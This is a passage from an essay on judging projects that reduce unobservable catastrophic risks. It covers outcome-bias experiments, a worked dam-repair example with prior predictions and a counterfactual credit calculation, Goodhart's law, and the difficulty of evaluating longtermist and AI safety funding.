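Another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, so the decision-maker could not have had hidden knowledge. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. So an evaluator who somehow learned what would have happened without the works might judge the council less fairly as a result.

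In the last experiment, students read about a classmate who drew cards for both of them, and each red card won them $20 each. Some read that he drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. Among students who read that he drew red both times, 13 became more willing to let him choose for them and one became less willing. Among those who read that he drew black both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The students therefore trusted him more when he had made the worse decision.

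*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a larger gap than in 1988. But most of them thought outcomes *should* count, so they may have been following their own standard rather than making a mistake. The clearest evidence of a mistake comes from the 44 who said outcomes should not count but still gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

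FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a register of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the 1988 study. Dolan (2024), in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, reports a similar effect among experienced pilots judging simulated flights. However, *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm a related finding, that chance outcomes affect how ethical a decision seems to people.

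When the danger is human extinction, the bias will mostly favour past decision-makers. Every reviewer lives in a world that survived, so reviewers will tend to be too kind both to people who took precautions and to people who ignored the danger.

### What a review can still check

Even without a useful outcome, an evaluator can find out:

- whether the promised work took place
- whether the predicted intermediate results appeared, as researchers can check for pathogen detection
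- whether somebody else would have done the work anyway
- whether the people who made the predictions were well calibrated on the questions that did resolve

Suppose the council's engineers attribute two percentage points of the dam's 10% risk of failure to water seeping through the foundations, and the other eight to everything else, mostly floods. They propose to inject cement under the dam, which they expect to halve the water pressure there and so halve the risk from seepage. That would lower the total risk from 10% to 9%. Before the council votes, the engineers write down what they expect to see.

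| Prediction | Probability stated beforehand | What the evaluator finds later |
|---|---|---|
| Cement samples reach the planned strength | 95% | They do |
| The works take no more than a year | 80% | They take 19 months |
| Seepage at the foot of the dam falls by at least half | 75% | It falls by 55% |
| Water pressure in the foundations falls by at least half | 70% | It falls by 40% |

The contractor did the work, and it had an effect. Using the engineers' own assumption that the risk from seepage is proportional to the pressure, the evaluator estimates that the works lowered the probability of failure by 40% of two percentage points, or 0.8. She then finds that the regional dam authority had been considering the same works at its own expense. She thinks there was a 25% chance that it would have gone ahead just as soon, so she credits the council with three quarters of the reduction:

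0.75 × 0.008 × 20,000 = 120 lives in expectation

This is 80 fewer than the council expected, though the authority may have used the money it saved to strengthen another dam. Only part of the shortfall counts against the council's decision. The council had no way of knowing that the pressure would fall by less than half, but it could have learned of the authority's interest with one phone call. Failing to make that call would have been a mistake even if the authority had no such plans.

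The evaluator still has to trust the engineers' figure of two percentage points. If seepage had accounted for only one point, the works would have saved 60 lives in expectation, and every entry in the table would be the same.

Four predictions are also too few to show whether the engineers are overconfident. But suppose that, on earlier projects, they made 100 predictions with 90% confidence and only 78 came true. Well-calibrated engineers would get about 90 right, give or take three, so she should trust their other figures less. She should give a good record less weight than a bad one, because engineers who predict seepage well can still be bad at estimating rare disasters.

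If the engineers had not written their predictions down first, they could have reported the fall in seepage and left out the pressure. The evaluator's memory is a poor substitute for a written record. Baron and Hershey describe an earlier experiment by Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew how a story ended overestimated how likely that ending had seemed to people who didn't know it.

Funders have begun to publish reviews of their own grants. Manifund, which gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to distribute to AI safety projects, discusses both successes and poor fits. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* says that Manifund's experts were the first to fund a research organisation called Timaeus, but not its biggest funders. It claims that the work happened some months sooner as a result, which is more modest and more believable than claiming it would never have happened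 otherwise. Still, a funder reviewing its own grants has an interest in finding successes.

### Paying for success afterwards

With a single shared risk, a funder can't sensibly wait and base payment on the final outcome. A bonus of $10 million if the dam stands is worth $9.1 million in expectation to a contractor who does the works and $9 million to one who doesn't. If the works cost more than $100,000, he earns more by skipping them. Paying for verified steps, such as the fall in water pressure, gives him a much stronger reason to do the works.

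Outcome bias could also encourage worse decisions. *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (Loewenfeld, 2025) describes a planned experiment in which agents choose between two lotteries, one of which stochastically dominates the other. Their employers see the choice and the results of both lotteries, then decide whether to pay a bonus. The experiment would test whether these bonuses can encourage agents to choose the worse lottery.

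Suppose an agent must choose between two lotteries, A and B, before rolling a die. B pays the number rolled, in dollars. A pays $6.10 on a one and 90 cents less than B on any other number. A is better, because when each lottery's prizes are ranked from lowest to highest, each of A's is ten cents more than B's. But B pays more than A on five of the six possible rolls. If employers reward whoever picked the lottery that paid more, agents should pick B.

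### Why long-term projects have no GiveWell

Eevee (2023) asked on an effective altruism forum why no organisation evaluates "longtermist" projects, which aim to improve the far future, the way GiveWell evaluates health charities. Commenters on *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* disagreed about how much anyone could measure.

Sceptics argued that nobody can observe how much a charity has reduced the risk of extinction, so any estimate would mostly reflect the evaluator's view of the world and could mislead donors who knew less. They thought the best anyone could do was to judge people's track records and the quality of their reasoning. One contributor also objected that a funder could justify any grant by adjusting the estimated probabilities.

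Others replied that rough numbers are better than none. One measured projects in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. A campaign for a law on training advanced AI systems might have a 4% chance of success and lower the risk by one percentage point if it succeeded, which comes to 400 microdooms. For a year of research on controlling AI, the contributor assumed that 3,000 person-years had solved 1% of the problem, and that a full solution was half of what humanity needs:

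0.5 × 0.01 / 3,000 ≈ 1.7 microdooms

The contributor called both estimates "terrible", but thought that even a few hours' work would improve them a great deal.

Such estimates can distinguish projects that differ greatly. Suppose each estimate has a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of ten of the true value, and the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low on a logarithmic scale. If both projects help at all, there is about a 95% chance that the one estimated at 400 microdooms is better. If the two estimates differed only by a factor of three, the chance that the higher-rated project is better would be about 63%, compared with 50% for a guess.

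The assumption that both projects help is a weak point. The same contributor said that a badly written law might be worth minus five percentage points instead of plus one. If the chance of such a law is more than one in six, the campaign does harm in expectation, however carefully someone estimated the 4%.

The quality of reasoning is also hard to judge, because people disagree about what good reasoning is. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* uses Holden Karnofsky's distinction between sequence thinking and cluster thinking. A funder who uses sequence thinking puts a best guess for every factor into one calculation and accepts the result. One who uses cluster thinking considers several separate arguments and limits how much any uncertain one can count. Each would rate the other's reasoning poorly. The essay compares a grant to lawyers drafting a treaty on space settlement with a grant for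 malaria medicine. A sequence thinker might fund the lawyers because so many future lives are at stake. A cluster thinker would probably choose the medicine, because the lawyers have little influence and no record of getting treaties adopted.

Contributors to the forum discussion also gave practical reasons for the lack of an evaluator. A few large funders provide most of the money and do their own research. Capable people often prefer working on the problems to reviewing others' work. Projects change quickly, so reviews soon go out of date. One contributor, who writes as Larks, had reviewed AI safety organisations for years but found the work painful and wasn't sure how many people it helped.

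Staff of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, described an approach between rules of thumb and GiveWell's calculations. They use more numbers where the subject allows it, as with climate change and nuclear risk. This seems the most reasonable position, since the case for numbers is much stronger in some fields than in others.

### Attempts at evaluation

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Nuño Sempere (2021) tested how far he could evaluate organisations with numbers, but he did not reach estimates he could use to rank them. One of them was the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to produce food if, for example, a nuclear war blocked out the sun. ALLFED's model gave about 95% confidence that extra money for this work would do more good than extra money for reducing the risk from AI. When Sempere entered his own estimates, he got about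 50%.

Both sides of the debate could use this result. He could see from the model exactly which inputs he disagreed with, and he concluded that the case for working on emergency food was fairly solid even on his less favourable figures. But nobody can check most of those inputs against events, so the gap between 95% and 50% remains.

Sempere also counted his own mistakes, finding two significant ones in his earlier review of 24 grants and significant errors in his evaluations of at least three of ten prize-winning essays. Such errors are harder to discover when the risk is unobservable than in reviews of bed nets.

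More recent attempts have not gone much further. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* was based on about 20 hours of thought, and its author expected that 100 hours would have changed the conclusions considerably. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for public estimates of how much a $10 million donation would reduce the risk of extinction from AI. One reply was simply "no". Another came from Longview Philanthropy, which does use cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises donors giving more than $100,000 a year.

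Giving What We Can (GWWC), which encourages people to give to effective charities, also evaluates charity evaluators. Its last assessment of two funds for reducing catastrophic risks was in 2023, and *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* lists both funds among its next priorities.

### When people are paid to improve a proxy

Intermediate results may stop tracking the risk once somebody has a reason to improve them. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target. If the council pays the contractor according to how far seepage falls, he could block the drains at the foot of the dam. Measured seepage would fall, but pressure would build up inside the dam and make a failure more likely.

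Health programmes have the same problem, but their evaluators can count deaths as a final check. At the dam, an evaluator can make cheating harder by measuring pressure as well as seepage and by leaving some tests unannounced. She can also use proxies to learn which methods work but not to set payments, so that people have less reason to distort the results.

Proxies can mislead even when nobody cheats. Sempere notes that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, mainly tracked how many people changed their career plans, although its own review estimated that such changes captured only a minority of the charity's value. An organisation in that position might cut its most useful work because that work doesn't affect the number it tracks.

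### Evaluators who share the funder's assumptions

A review of reasoning is also much less reassuring if the reviewer thinks like the funder. Suppose a funder's basic view of a danger has a 20% chance of being wrong. Suppose too that an independent reviewer would notice such an error 70% of the time, a like-minded one would notice it 10% of the time, and neither would object to a correct view. The chance that the funder is wrong falls to 7% if the independent reviewer finds no error, but only to 18% if the like-minded reviewer finds none.

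There are signs of this problem in practice. One contributor to the 2023 discussion thought that longtermists were too friendly to evaluate each other candidly. When Sempere assessed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, he found its influence on policy so hard to trace that he was tempted to defer to Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had given it $55 million. A donor who treated his favourable verdict as a second opinion would have counted the funder's opinion twice. Sempere also judged researchers at another institute partly by whether their work was valuable "according to my values", and commenters called the result almost unfairly subjective.

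Outside reviewers would bring different assumptions, but they might know less about the subject or reject the project's aim. These drawbacks matter less for factual checks. An engineer who thinks a dam programme is a waste of money can still test the cement, and her result will be more convincing because she had no wish for it to succeed.

### Whether later generations will know better

Historians may eventually judge today's efforts better than we can, because they could read archives that are now secret and would know more about what causes wars. If they found that a general had called off an attack because of a message on a newly installed hotline, they would have direct evidence that the hotline mattered when it was needed, much like the river gauge reading at the dam. Even without such evidence, they might find good reasons to think that an institution had made a great war less likely.

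Later researchers would still have only one history to study. Better evidence about the risk wouldn't change whether a past decision was wise, but archives would help them judge it by showing what people knew at the time.

Greaves's work on what she calls cluelessness raises a deeper difficulty, because even people living 1,000 years from now could at best measure the effects of our actions up to their own time. They would be as ignorant as we are about later effects, which may matter far more.

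We can ignore effects that seem just as likely whatever we do, such as the chance birth of a tyrant in the example of the stranger crossing the road. Greaves is more concerned about cases with real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. For example, bed nets save children, which may change the size of later populations, with good and bad consequences for prosperity, politics and the environment. The trials measured the deaths prevented but not those later effects.

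A historian would not need to know every later effect of a treaty to conclude that it had made extinction less likely up to her own time. Whether that was good overall would depend partly on how people live in the centuries after her death.
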